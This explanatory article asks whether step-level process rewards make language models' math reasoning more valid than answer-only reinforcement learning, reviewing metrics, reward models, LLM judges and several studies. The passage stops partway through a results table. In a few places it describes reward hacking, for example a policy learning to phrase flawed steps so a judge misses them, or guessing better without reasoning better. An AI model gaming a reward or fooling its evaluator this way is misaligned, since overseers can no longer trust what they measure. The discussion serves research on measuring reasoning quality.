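# Do step-level rewards make a model's reasoning steps more valid?

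## How flawed steps behind right answers are defined and counted

Language models usually solve a math problem by writing out their reasoning and then stating an answer. Developers improve this ability with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts, a program or a second model scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The score usually depends only on the final answer, because a program can check that easily, but it can also depend on the reasoning steps.

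The two can come apart. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, printed a case from a model that they had trained on final answers only. Tyrion changes his face mask two times every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use every 2 days? The model multiplied 3 by 2 and got 6 masks a day, which is right. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2 and answered 12. Twelve is correct. The reason for the last multiplication is nonsense, and no check of the answer will find it. (They chose the example for its badness; most flawed steps are less comic.)

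The question is whether rewarding steps reduces the number of sentences like that one. The comparison is clearest when both models answer equally well, because a model that solves more problems will make fewer mistakes of every kind, whatever its reward.

### Rewards and what they attach to

The model being trained is called the *policy*. It takes the problem and the text so far and gives probabilities for the next step, or for the next token (a word or piece of a word). Its written reasoning, from the first step to the final answer, is a *trace*. An *outcome reward* depends only on whether the final answer is right, so every trace about Tyrion that ends in 12 gets the same reward. When an automatic check of the answer supplies that reward, the training is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A *process reward* depends on the quality of the reasoning. It can score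 each step, so that the sentence about days loses points and the one before it keeps them, or it can give the whole trace one score.

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) is a widely used algorithm for training a model on such rewards. In the version described in *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025), it samples a group of solutions to one problem, subtracts the group's mean reward from each solution's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If 2 of 8 solutions are right, and the reward is 1 for a right solution and 0 for a wrong one, the right ones score about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. The algorithm then raises the probability of every token in the right solutions and lowers the probability of every token in the wrong ones. Under an outcome reward, the nonsense about days therefore gets the same +1.73 as the sound arithmetic before it.

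A simple program cannot grade an English sentence, so process rewards often come from another model. A *process reward model* (PRM) learns to score each step of a trace. An *outcome-supervised reward model* (ORM) learns to predict from the trace whether its final answer is right. Unlike an answer checker, an ORM has no answer key, so it can give a low score to a trace that ends correctly. Either model can supply rewards in training or be used for *reranking*, which means sampling many solutions and using the reward model to select the one to output. Any learned scorer is open to *reward hacking*, where the policy raises the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure.

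The best-known result in favour of process supervision is about reranking. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) drew 1,860 solutions per problem from one fixed model. Grading the chosen solutions by final answer, they got 78.2% of competition problems right when a PRM chose the solution and 72.4% when an ORM did. They did not train the policy that wrote the solutions, although OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), described the work as "rewarding each correct step of reasoning".

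### Two measures, and which traces to compare

A solution with a right final answer and at least one flawed step is a *false positive*. Studies count false positives in two ways. The *trace error rate* is their share among right-answer solutions. *Soundness* is the share of all problems on which the answer is right and the reasoning valid. With accuracy as the share of problems answered correctly, soundness equals accuracy times the unflawed fraction, which rearranges to

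trace error rate = 1 − soundness / accuracy.

A policy with 80% accuracy and 72% soundness has a trace error rate of 10%, while one with 60% accuracy and 57% soundness has a rate of 5%. The second policy's reasoning is more often valid when its answer is right, but the first produces more solutions that are both right and valid. Uesato and colleagues preferred the trace error rate for safety reasons, because users can easily filter out wrong answers, but that filter misses bad arguments for right answers. CoT-Pass@K, a metric related to soundness, measures whether at least one of K traces is both right and valid.

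The trace error rate counts flawed traces only among those with right answers, because the share of flawed traces among all traces also depends on accuracy. A wrong answer nearly always has a wrong step behind it. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had mathematicians inspect solutions to school and competition problems, and wrong-answer solutions in which the experts found no error made up less than 1% of cases. The overall share of flawed traces is therefore very nearly 1 minus soundness. If the trace error rate stays at 10% while accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, that overall share falls from 46% to 28%.

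Looking only at right-answer traces removes that effect but introduces another, because the two policies may be right on different problems, and false positives are far more common on hard problems. Among right-answer solutions from a dozen open 2024 models, Zheng and colleagues found flawed steps in 3.5% on GSM8K (grade-school word problems), 18.8% on MATH (competition problems) and, at olympiad level, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH.

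A simple model from Ye and colleagues helps explain the climb. Let α be the chance that the policy reasons validly and ε the chance that invalid reasoning reaches the right answer anyway. If valid reasoning always succeeds, accuracy is α + ε(1 − α), and the trace error rate is ε(1 − α) divided by that sum. With ε fixed at 0.1, the trace error rate is about 1% on easy problems with α = 0.9 and about 29% on hard ones with α = 0.2. Invalid reasoning is equally likely to reach the right answer in both cases, but it accounts for more of the right answers on hard problems because it is more common there.

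A policy that improves can therefore look worse. For example, a policy might solve 50 easy problems with 2 flawed traces. After more training, it might solve the same 50 with 1 flawed trace, plus 20 hard problems with 6 flawed traces. Its trace error rate would rise from 4% to 10%.

Comparing the policies only on problems that both solve introduces its own selection effect, which can hide the effect under study. Suppose policy A gets 60 of 100 problems right, 12 of them through flawed steps. Policy B writes valid solutions to the 48 problems that A solved properly and gets the rest wrong. On the 48 shared problems, neither policy has a false positive. A's trace error rate is 20% and B's is 0%, but soundness is 48% for both. The right summary depends on the question being asked, so a comparison that reports only one of these three measures is hard to interpret. Shared problems also tend to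 be easier, which leaves little room for improvement.

### What makes a step flawed

"Step quality" covers at least four properties, and an experiment that improves one may leave the others where they were.

Logical correctness, the simplest criterion, requires a step to be true or to follow from what came before. The sentence about two days in a day fails it. Ye and colleagues reproduce another solution that fails it, for a puzzle about finding a counterfeit among coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. The first step is to weigh the 1 and 2 gram coins against the 3 and 5 gram coins. Those sides would differ even if every coin were genuine, so the deductions from the tilt have no basis, but the solution ends with the correct number of weighings, 2.

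A step is justified when there is no gap between it and what came before. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) calls this coherence and gives the example of a trace that says to add 42 to 16 when nothing earlier explains the 42. The sum may be right, but the reader has no reason to believe it. The acceptable size of a gap is partly a matter of taste. The survey notes that annotators in two projects disagreed over whether an explanation must state that a part of something is present in that thing. Definitions of error also treat missing justifications differently. Zheng and colleagues counted one as an error if it affected the solution's validity. The 2022 raters had instructions to flag false information and steps that blocked the way to the solution, so they might have accepted an unexplained jump to the right number.

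The third property, support from a supplied text, matters when the problem comes with documents or stated facts. If the text gives Einstein's death as 1955 and the trace gives 1965, the step lacks support even if every later inference from it is valid. Judging support is a different skill from judging logic. On one commonsense reasoning benchmark that Lee and Hockenmaier reviewed, evaluators' scores for support and validity correlated only weakly. Scores for validity and justification correlated much more strongly on another benchmark.

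Steps can also be judged by reliance, meaning whether the model used the step to reach its answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing this by changing a step that should matter and checking whether the answer changes. Reliance is independent of correctness, since a model can depend on a false step or write a flawless derivation that had no influence on its answer.

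Lee and Hockenmaier document that "faithfulness" means reliance in some papers and agreement with the problem or the earlier steps in others. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) has LLM judges give separate marks from 1 to 5 for faithfulness, utility, coherence and factuality, and the factuality mark covers both false facts and claims that the problem doesn't support. A gain in "reasoning quality" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which property the judge scored.

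Whichever property they judge, most studies count flawed traces rather than flawed steps, because it is unclear whether steps after the first error should count as flawed. Zheng and colleagues point out that if a trace computes x = 2 where x should be 3 and then does faultless algebra with the 2, the algebra could be called correct or incorrect. They asked their experts to identify only the first error. Even this is awkward when a trace backtracks, because a wrong step followed by "wait, this is not correct" is repaired within the trace. Lee and Hockenmaier observe that existing measures still penalise such steps.

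### Human raters, LLM judges and theorem provers

Human experts can catch the widest range of faults, including a misread problem or an argument that proves something slightly different from what the problem asks, but they are slow and often disagree. Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level mathematics, tested them, and gave them reference solutions. Three experts reviewed each solution, and a fourth and fifth joined if needed until three agreed. The researchers excluded the roughly 30% of solutions that never reached agreement. On Omni-MATH, the first three experts agreed on 80.1% of the solutions finally labelled sound but only 47.8% of those labelled flawed. The percentages of false positives above therefore describe the clearer cases. If the disputed solutions were more often subtly wrong, the true shares are higher.

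Flawed steps are harder to spot when the final answer is right, because nothing signals an error. In the 2022 experiment, two raters gave the same verdict on 87% of right-answer traces, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was only 0.34. When nearly every trace is sound, two raters who mark "sound" by default will agree most of the time. For doubtful cases, Lightman and colleagues let labellers mark steps that were subtly misleading, or valid but unpromising, as "neutral", which postponed the decision about how to count them.

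An *LLM judge* is a language model that reads the trace and decides whether it contains an error. It is cheap enough to run on thousands of traces, and like a human it can look for gaps as well as false statements. Its weakness is that it misses real errors and flags sound work, at rates that vary enormously with the model and the material. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, collected such rates on the expert-labelled ProcessBench solutions. Three of the models they tested:

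| LLM judge | MATH: first error located | MATH: sound traces passed | Omni-MATH: first error located | Omni-MATH: sound traces passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | 83.5% | 95.1% | 74.8% | 91.7% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 54.4% | 76.6% | 45.2% | 65.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct (Alibaba) | 46.3% | 93.1% | 36.6% | 90.9% |

These models date from 2024, and much stronger ones now exist, but the spread still matters because many experiments on process rewards used judges from that period. The scoring behind the catch rates was also somewhat strict, since a judge got credit only if it named the exact first wrong step, which is more than a trace error rate requires. Ye and colleagues, for example, report that 26.28% of a 7-billion-parameter model's right-answer solutions are flawed, but this figure counts verdicts by Anthropic's model Claude, so it reflects any errors Claude makes on those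 problems.

A *theorem prover* is a program that checks by fixed rules whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Once a step is in the prover's formal language, the verdict is practically certain and doesn't depend on how persuasively the step was worded. Nwadike and colleagues recommend mechanical checks wherever they are possible and treat rubric-based judging as a fallback that yields weaker evidence. But the English sentence must first be translated into a formula, often by a language model, and the prover checks only the formula. A bad translation can make a valid step fail or a false one pass. A prover that searches for a proof by itself may also fill in a gap that the trace never justified. Provers also don't detect steps that are valid but pointless.

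### Monte Carlo step values

The remaining way to judge a step doesn't require reading it. One cuts the trace off after the step, has a model (the "completer") finish the solution several times, and calculates the share of completions that reach the right final answer. This share is the *Monte Carlo step value*. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) built a PRM on this idea to avoid paying human labellers, and defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. Its soft label for a step is the share itself, and its hard label is 1 if any completion reaches the right answer and 0 if none does.

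If the Tyrion trace is cut after the words "there are 2 days in a day", the remaining text still includes the earlier result of 6 masks a day and the question about 2 days. If 7 of 8 completions from that point answer 12, which is plausible, the false statement gets a soft label of 0.875 and a hard label of 1. A policy rewarded with such labels would earn almost no extra reward by avoiding the statement.

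The opposite mistake happens on hard problems, where a correct step gets 0 if the completer is too weak to finish from there. In both directions, according to *SCAN* (2025), the label estimates the completer's potential to reach the answer, not the correctness of the current step. The label therefore measures how useful the step is to one particular model.

Sampling more completions per step does not fix this. Wang and colleagues compared hard labels with their own manual labels on 160 grade-school steps and found 86% agreement with 4 completions per step. Agreement declined as the number of completions grew, which they attributed to false positives. More completions give a false step more chances to reach the right answer. If the completer has a 20% chance of recovering from a false step, at least one completion succeeds in 59% of batches of 4 and 83% of batches of 8. *Improve Mathematical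 Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) adopts the any-success rule "regardless of false positives". Soft labels do not rise with the number of completions in this way, but they are noisy when there are few. If the true chance of success is one half, the share of successes in a batch of 8 has a standard deviation of about 0.18. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) therefore proposes training on the count of successes as a noisy observation, which addresses the noise but not the difference between usefulness and validity.

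A comparison by Zhang and colleagues shows how much that difference matters in practice. They fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model twice, once on Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels and once on PRM800K, the human step labels that Lightman and colleagues released. They tested both PRMs on 259 Omni-MATH solutions with right answers and flawed steps. The PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels found the error in 1.2% of them, and the one trained on human labels found it in 28.2%, despite its smaller training set. So a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels misses nearly all false positives. This is expected, because a false positive is by definition a trace whose errors did not prevent the right answer.

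Wang and colleagues then trained policies with their PRM, giving a reward after each step. A 7-billion-parameter model rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, compared with 81.8% when an ORM provided the reward. They measured only final answers, so the experiment offers no evidence about the validity of the steps.

### What judge errors do to the count

False positives are often rare, and this makes even a good judge misleading. Suppose 5% of right-answer traces are flawed, and the judge catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. It reports

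0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.045 + 0.0475 = 9.25%.

The reported rate is nearly double the true one, and just over half of the flagged traces contain no flawed steps. In general, with true rate e, catch rate h and false-alarm rate f, the judge's reported rate is e·h + (1 − e)·f. Anyone who has measured h and f on expert-labeled traces can calculate e = (reported rate − f) / (h − f).

When comparing two policies, whether the judge treats both alike matters more than the absolute level. If h and f are the same for both, the reported difference is the true difference times (h − f), so it shrinks but keeps its sign. For example, a true fall from 10% to 5% is reported as a fall from 13.5% to 9.25%. A weak judge hides most of the difference. At GPT-4o's rates on Omni-MATH, h − f is about 0.11, so a true gap of ten points would appear as about one point.

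Training can easily make the judge's error rates differ between policies. One cause is trace length. If a judge wrongly flags each sound step with a probability of 0.5%, independently of the others, it flags about 5% of sound ten-step traces and about 10% of sound twenty-step traces, so a policy that has only learned to write more steps seems to reason worse. Reward hacking is a more serious cause. Suppose a policy trained against a judge learns to phrase its errors so that the judge catches 50% of them instead of 90%. If 5% of traces are still flawed and the judge still wrongly flags 5% of sound ones, the reported rate of flawed traces falls from 9.25% to 7.25% even though the reasoning has not improved. Measuring with a judge that supplied no part of the reward reduces this risk, though two language models may share the same blind spots. Human labels on even a few hundred traces from each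 policy would show whether the catch rate has changed.

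## What training on final answers alone does to the steps

Training on final answers doesn't score individual steps, but it can still improve them, because valid reasoning usually reaches the right answer more often than invalid reasoning does. Step-level rewards are worth the extra effort only if they remove flaws that remain after training on final answers.

### The incentive in an outcome reward

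In the simple model from Ye and colleagues, valid reasoning always succeeds and accuracy is α + ε(1 − α), where α is the chance of valid reasoning and ε the chance that invalid reasoning reaches the right answer anyway. If a right answer earns 1, this is also the expected reward. The first term comes from valid traces and the second from false positives, so two policies can earn almost the same reward with very different trace error rates:

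| Type of question | α | ε | Expected reward (accuracy) | Soundness | Trace error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True or false | 0.2 | 0.5 | 60% | 20% | 67% |
| Answer is a large integer | 0.6 | 0.01 | 60.4% | 60% | 0.7% |

Guessing on a true/false question gives the right answer half the time, and two thirds of the policy's right answers on these questions rest on invalid reasoning. When the answer is a large integer, guessing almost never works, so nearly every right answer rests on valid reasoning.

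The two policies also gain most from different kinds of improvement. Raising α by 0.1 adds 0.1 × (1 − ε) to the expected reward, and raising ε by 0.1 adds 0.1 × (1 − α). For the true/false policy, better reasoning adds 0.05 and better guessing adds 0.08. It might guess better by learning, for example, that statements containing the word "always" are usually false. For the integer policy, better reasoning adds 0.099 and better guessing adds 0.04. Ye and colleagues call it outcome reward hacking when better guessing raises the reward without better reasoning.

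The model leaves out a good deal. Valid reasoning can still fail, because a trace can hit the length limit or state its answer in a form the checker can't read. Both α and ε vary from problem to problem. The model counts a rounding slip and a false theorem as equally invalid. It also matters that ε averages over flawed methods that nearly always work and ones that almost never do. The formula gives the reward for each combination of α and ε, but it can't predict which of the two will change in training.

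### A theorem in favour of answer-only training

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that α will rise. They drop the assumption that valid reasoning always succeeds. Call its chance of success γ (their own letters differ). The mean reward in a large group of samples is then μ = αγ + (1 − α)ε. With σ as the standard deviation of the rewards, the average GRPO scores are

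valid traces: (γ − μ)/σ = (1 − α)(γ − ε)/σ

invalid traces: (ε − μ)/σ = −α(γ − ε)/σ.

If γ is greater than ε, then on average valid traces score above zero and invalid traces score below zero, so each update should make valid reasoning more likely.

The theorem assumes that valid reasoning succeeds more often than invalid reasoning on the given problem, which Wen and colleagues expect of any model with good pretraining. It also assumes a large group with both right and wrong answers, because σ is zero when the answers are all right or all wrong. The result covers only the training problems and doesn't guarantee that valid reasoning will carry over to new ones.

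The pressure against invalid traces is weaker when answers are easier to guess. With γ = 1, the integer policy's invalid traces score −1.21 on average, while those of the true/false policy average only −0.20. That −0.20 combines two groups. Invalid traces that end in a wrong answer score −1.22, and those that end in the right answer score +0.82, the same as valid traces.

This is a problem if the successful flawed traces share a method. Suppose that out of 100 samples for one problem, 20 are valid, 40 use an unsound shortcut that happens to work on this problem, and 40 are invalid and reach a wrong answer. Here α is 0.2, ε is 0.5 and γ is 1, so the theorem applies. If training eliminates the traces with wrong answers and scales up the other two kinds by the same factor, 100 new samples will contain about 33 valid traces and 67 shortcuts. Valid reasoning has become more common, as the theorem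 predicts, and accuracy has risen from 60% to 100%, but the trace error rate is still 67%. It will stay there because every sample now has the right answer and GRPO gives them all a score of zero. Wen and colleagues expect ε to fall during training as the policy loses its spurious associations, but in this example it rises to 1.

The proof would also apply to any other habit that goes with right answers, whether or not the habit is sound. Wen and colleagues replace "correct" and "incorrect" with "long" and "short", and conclude that training lengthens traces if long ones succeed more often. They also concede that their first assumption can fail. A base model may have learned falsehoods that happen to produce the right answer, and training then reinforces them. They suspect that something like this explains the poor readability and mixed languages in the traces of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the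 Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model.

### Competition problems before and after training

Experiments can show whether real training looks more like the theorem or the shortcut example. Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model from Alibaba, with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which Yu and colleagues had trained from it on 17,000 math problems with integer answers. The training used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with a reward that depended on the answer.

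The comparison was a reply to Yue and colleagues, who found in 2025 that base models catch up with their RLVR-trained versions on Pass@K, the share of problems for which at least one of K samples has the right answer. They concluded that RLVR only helps a model find reasoning it could already produce. Wen and colleagues objected that a base model with many attempts can also reach the right answer by luck. Answers in the AIME, an American competition, are integers from 0 to 999, so guessing uniformly at random would give a Pass@1024 of 64%.

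They therefore used CoT-Pass@K. If D of the G samples for a problem are both right and valid, the chance that a random K of them include at least one such sample is

1 − C(G − D, K) / C(G, K),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Take 8 samples, of which 4 have the right answer and only 1 is also valid. Pass@4 is 99% and CoT-Pass@4 is 50%. At K = 1, the metric averaged over problems is simply soundness.

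DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, judged each trace three times. Wen and colleagues plotted the results under three rules, accepting a trace if the judge found it sound at least once, most of the time or every time. On AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, the trained model scored well above the base model on CoT-Pass@K at every K up to 1,024, even though the base model caught up on ordinary Pass@K. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, whose problems the base model could not have memorised because they appeared after its training data ended. The effect was weaker on two other competition sets, MATH-500 and AMC23, where the base model already did well. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

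One of the base model's lucky answers was to a problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola and whose diagonals cross at the origin. The model's solution treated the rhombus as a square and placed the crossing point on the hyperbola instead of at the origin, but still reached the correct answer, 480.

Wen and colleagues checked the judge by hand, but mainly on cases like this one, where it had rejected the base model's reasoning behind a right answer. They agreed with the rejections, which suggests that the judge raises few false alarms on the base model's traces. The check provides little evidence about how often the judge misses subtle errors in the trained model's work, and such misses would exaggerate the trained model's lead. Repeated readings help only in part. If each reading independently had a 20% chance of missing an error, all three would miss it less than 1% of the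 time, but if the judge can't recognise an error, it will miss it every time. The judge's instructions also count missing steps as errors, so some of the gap may come from the trained model writing out its steps more fully.

The same team also ran the DAPO training themselves and judged the traces as it progressed. Their run reached about 44% on AIME 2024, short of the 50% or more that Yu and colleagues reported. They called a training problem easy if the base model solved it at least once in 64 attempts. After 180 training steps, accuracy on most easy problems was close to 100%. The share of correct answers with valid traces also rose from the start, but more slowly, and many flawed traces remained. Accuracy also rose faster than validity on the hard problems.

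In the 2026 version of Wen and colleagues' paper, after 400 training steps, the policy answered most of the training problems it had mastered correctly nearly every time. On the median problem, about 70% of the right answers had valid reasoning, a trace error rate of about 30%. The reasoning steps had improved, as the theorem predicted, but the remaining errors look like the shortcut example. An outcome reward can do little more to fix them, because a group in which all answers are right produces no training signal.

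The true share of flawed traces could differ from 30%, depending on the judge's accuracy. If the judge catches 90% of flawed traces and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones, the true share is (0.30 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 25%. The traces also come from problems the policy trained on many times, so the rate on new problems of the same difficulty could differ.

Wen and colleagues also fine-tuned fresh copies of the base model on traces from different stages of the run. Copies trained on later traces solved more test problems, and this was generally true even when the judge had found errors in the traces. Fine-tuning on the final model's traces nearly reproduced its accuracy. The researchers take this as evidence that even the flawed traces had improved. That may well be true, but the test measures how useful traces are for teaching a model to reach right answers, and traces with false steps can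 evidently be quite useful for that.

### Grade-school problems and local coherence

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, warn against treating this kind of improvement as proof of valid reasoning. They call a trace coherent if its steps contain no detectable errors, and valid if it is logically sound as a whole. Every valid trace is coherent, but a coherent trace may be invalid. For example, a proof by cases may contain only true statements but omit a case.

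In one study, researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on GSM8K with GRPO. GPT-4o then translated each solution into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about "all" and "some", and labelled any errors as false premises, false rules, arithmetic mistakes or formatting faults. Of the problems that only the trained model solved, about 85% had a coherent solution from the trained model, compared with 0% from the base model. On problems that both models solved, the trained model reached up to 96%, also higher than the base model.

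The base model could only score 0% on the problems it got wrong, because Samineni and colleagues gave credit for coherence only when the answer was right. The comparison on problems that both models solved is more informative because it holds the answers equal, and it suggests fewer errors after answer-only training.

However, the judge, GPT-4o, was weak. On a test of 100 solutions without errors and 25 with each of four types of error, it chose the right label 57.8% of the time. Answering "no error" every time would have scored 50%. The researchers also told it not to flag anything when in doubt, which raises both models' coherence scores.

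The two papers differ greatly in tone, but their data agree. Both teams found that answer-only training raised the share of right answers with no detected error in their steps. The share was higher in the GSM8K experiment, as expected on easier problems. Samineni and colleagues did not measure validity, so they could not count traces that are coherent but invalid. There may not be many on GSM8K, because their list of errors includes misreading the problem and leaving out necessary steps, and a grade-school solution that avoids every error on the list and reaches the right answer can be invalid in few other ways. The warning that coherent traces can be invalid matters more for the competition problems, where Wen and colleagues counted a trace as valid if an 8-billion-parameter model detected no errors in it.

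*Limits of Generalization in RLVR* provides better evidence that training can reinforce unsound methods. It covers two tasks, scheduling activities and finding the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers. Each problem had a single best solution, and a program could check solutions completely. RLVR improved scores under several reward designs, but often by reinforcing superficial heuristics instead of new reasoning. This is the shortcut example in practice, although two narrow tasks can't establish how common it is elsewhere.

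### False positives in finished models

Measurements on finished models show how much room a process reward has to improve the reasoning steps. They can't show that outcome rewards caused the flaws in those steps, because they don't compare models that differ only in the reward used in training.

For *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues asked human annotators to check solutions from Meta's Llama 3 models and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math models, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The annotators looked for skipped reasoning, logical errors, calculation errors and misunderstood concepts. They could ignore small slips that did not affect the answer.

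The clearest false positive came from the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Given an AIME problem about pairs of subsets, it wrote seven steps with headings for a formula, its simplification and a final calculation. It carried out none of them but still gave the correct answer, 245. Perhaps it had memorized the problem. Other cases were much milder. A Qwen model gave the sum ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 as about 3.318 when it is about 3.847, but the problem needed only the integer part, so the answer was still right.

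False positives were more common on harder problems. They were also more common in the general-purpose Llama models than in the Qwen models, which specialise in mathematics. The kind of training evidently mattered more than model size, since the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had a lower trace error rate on AIME problems than the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. This was mainly because the Llama model skipped more steps and made more logical errors.

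Wang, Yang and colleagues also found that more computation at the time of answering raised accuracy but left a gap between the share of answers that were right and the share that were right with valid reasoning. The gap persisted even when a PRM guided the search step by step. Scoring steps during a search is different from rewarding them in training, but the result is a reason not to assume that every use of step scores will remove false positives. None of the models in this study wrote the long traces typical of newer reasoning models.

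*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined such a model, NVIDIA's nemotron-3-super. The model attempted each of the 30 AIME 2026 problems 64 times, producing 1,920 traces that averaged about 13,000 tokens. Of these, 1,536 (80%) had the right answer. Four other open models looked for defects independently, then debated their findings under a moderator. This jury found at least one defect in 505 of the right-answer traces, a trace error rate of 32.9%. Soundness, the share of all 1,920 traces with the right answer and no defect found, was 53.7%.

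The jurors graded each defect as minor, major or fatal, and a single minor defect was enough to flag a trace. In one trace, the model wrote that a set couldn't contain consecutive numbers, then corrected this in the next step to say that it couldn't contain three consecutive numbers. The jury recorded the first statement as a minor defect. The same trace had a major defect, an argument for uniqueness that reached a true conclusion but considered only swaps of two elements and ignored longer cycles. Fatal defects are mostly false rules or facts that would also mislead on other problems. They averaged 0.17 per right-answer trace, so at most about 17% of those traces contained one.

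False alarms could also account for part of the 32.9%, because nobody checked the jury's findings on these traces by hand. Wang, Singh and colleagues tested similar juries on solutions with human labels. One jury consisted of the same four models plus nemotron-3-super itself. On Hard2Verify, where solutions average about 2,000 tokens, about 80% of the steps it flagged were wrong according to the human labels. On DeltaBench, a collection of long traces from reasoning models, the figure was only 16.8% for a jury of three copies of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

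Neither figure applies directly to AIME 2026, because the jurors, the traces and the scored units were different. But a long trace gives a jury many chances to be wrong. The nemotron-3-super traces had about 154 steps each. If the jury wrongly flagged one sound step in 500, and its errors were independent, it would flag at least one step in about 27% of flawless traces.

The jury could also have missed real flaws. It flagged 372 of the 384 traces with wrong answers (96.9%), but a juror that solves the problem itself can notice a wrong answer and then look for the cause. A right answer gives no such clue, so the jury could have caught a much smaller share of the flawed traces with right answers.

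## Grade-school problems judged by human raters, 2022

Isolating the effect of a reward requires policies that share a base model but differ in their training. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained several such policies and paid people to check their reasoning steps. This was the first broad comparison of process and outcome supervision on problems in ordinary language. Lightman and colleagues cite it as showing that process supervision reduces faulty reasoning that leads to right answers, but the results support a narrower claim, mostly about human-written examples and reranking.

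Every policy was built on the same pretrained model with 70 billion parameters. The problems came from GSM8K, with 7,118 for training, 256 for validation and 1,319 for testing. All the answers are integers, and the policies could call a calculator mid-sentence, which should have prevented most arithmetic errors.

### Starting points and training targets

The experiment had two starting points. For the prompted start, the researchers showed the base model five worked examples before each problem, without training it. For the supervised start, they fine-tuned it to imitate GSM8K's human-written solutions step by step. Uesato and colleagues count this as process-based training because people supply every step, but it involves no reward. If a policy with the supervised start reasons better, that is evidence that good examples help, but it doesn't show whether rewarding steps would.

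From these starting points, the researchers ran reinforcement learning by *expert iteration*. In each round, the policy writes many solutions to each training problem, a rule selects some of them, and the researchers fine-tune the policy on the selected solutions. The improved policy then writes the next batch. They ran five rounds and kept the model with the fewest wrong answers on the test problems, which makes the final-answer results look slightly better than they should. Unlike GRPO, expert iteration never directly lowers the probability of a bad trace, but only leaves it out of the training data.

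The selection rule does the work of a reward, and the researchers tried three:

- **Final-Answer RL** samples 96 traces per problem and keeps those with the right answer. The prompted runs kept all of them, and the supervised runs kept one at random for each problem.
- **ORM-RL** samples 96 traces and keeps the one that an ORM scores highest.
- **PRM-RL** samples 96 candidates for the next step, keeps the one that a PRM scores highest, and continues from there until the policy gives an answer or has written 15 steps.

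Only PRM-RL uses a process reward, given per step, and the researchers ran it only from the supervised start.

As in the shortcut example, selecting by final answer removes traces with wrong answers but doesn't change the ratio of valid traces to false positives. It can lower the trace error rate only indirectly, for example if sound methods carry over between problems better than unsound ones. A scorer that ranks valid traces above false positives can lower the rate directly.

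Both kinds of reward model predicted the word "correct" or "incorrect" after each step, and they differed in their training labels. The ORM's label for every step was the verdict on the final answer. The PRM's label was "correct" up to the first mistake and "incorrect" from there on. In the trace about Tyrion's face masks, every step would get the label "correct" for the ORM, because the final answer is right. For the PRM, the labels would change at the nonsense about days. (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the term "outcome reward model" to this paper, but describes its word-per-step design as the less usual one.)

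The two models also had very different amounts of training data. A program can label a trace by checking its final answer, so the ORM had 96 samples per training problem, about 680,000 traces in all. The PRM had only 1,560 traces, with steps labeled by humans. To make up for this, the researchers initialized the PRM with the trained ORM's parameters, so even the policy trained with step-level rewards depended heavily on outcome labels.

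### What the raters counted

The raters saw the problem, the GSM8K reference solution and the model's trace, and marked the first step with a major mistake, if they found one. Of 91 candidates, 21 passed the qualifying test by finding the first mistake in at least three of four solutions. For each of ten systems, two raters checked traces for 200 problems that the system had answered correctly. The published trace error rate is the average of the two raters' verdicts.

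The hand-picked Tyrion trace came from the prompted policy after Final-Answer RL. The researchers also printed five randomly chosen false positives from that policy, which give a fairer picture. In one, Sam wants to sell 120 crates of bread and sells 20, 15, 12 and 18. The trace adds these up to 55 instead of 65, then subtracts 55 from 120 to get 65. It then treats 65 as the number sold and subtracts that from 120. The two mistakes cancel out, so the trace correctly concludes that Sam fell short by 55.

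Two of the five traces look like false alarms. A rater rejected one because of a blank line, though the researchers note that they would have accepted it. In the other, the flagged step multiplies 60 cookies by $0.10 and gets $6, which is right apart from stray digits in the calculator's output. Five traces are too few to correct the published rates, but they show that some recorded flaws are not reasoning errors.

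### The ten systems

Each system sampled 96 solutions per test problem and output one of them. With majority voting, it took the most common final answer and output a random solution that reached it. With reranking, a reward model scored every solution. The system took the answer whose solutions had the highest total score, then output the highest-scoring of those solutions.

Each bracketed range in the table runs from the share of traces that both raters flagged to the share that at least one rater flagged. The soundness figures can be calculated from the other two columns.

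| Start | Reinforcement learning | Selection | Trace error rate | Wrong answers | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Final-Answer RL | Majority vote | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) | 23.5% | 61.4% |
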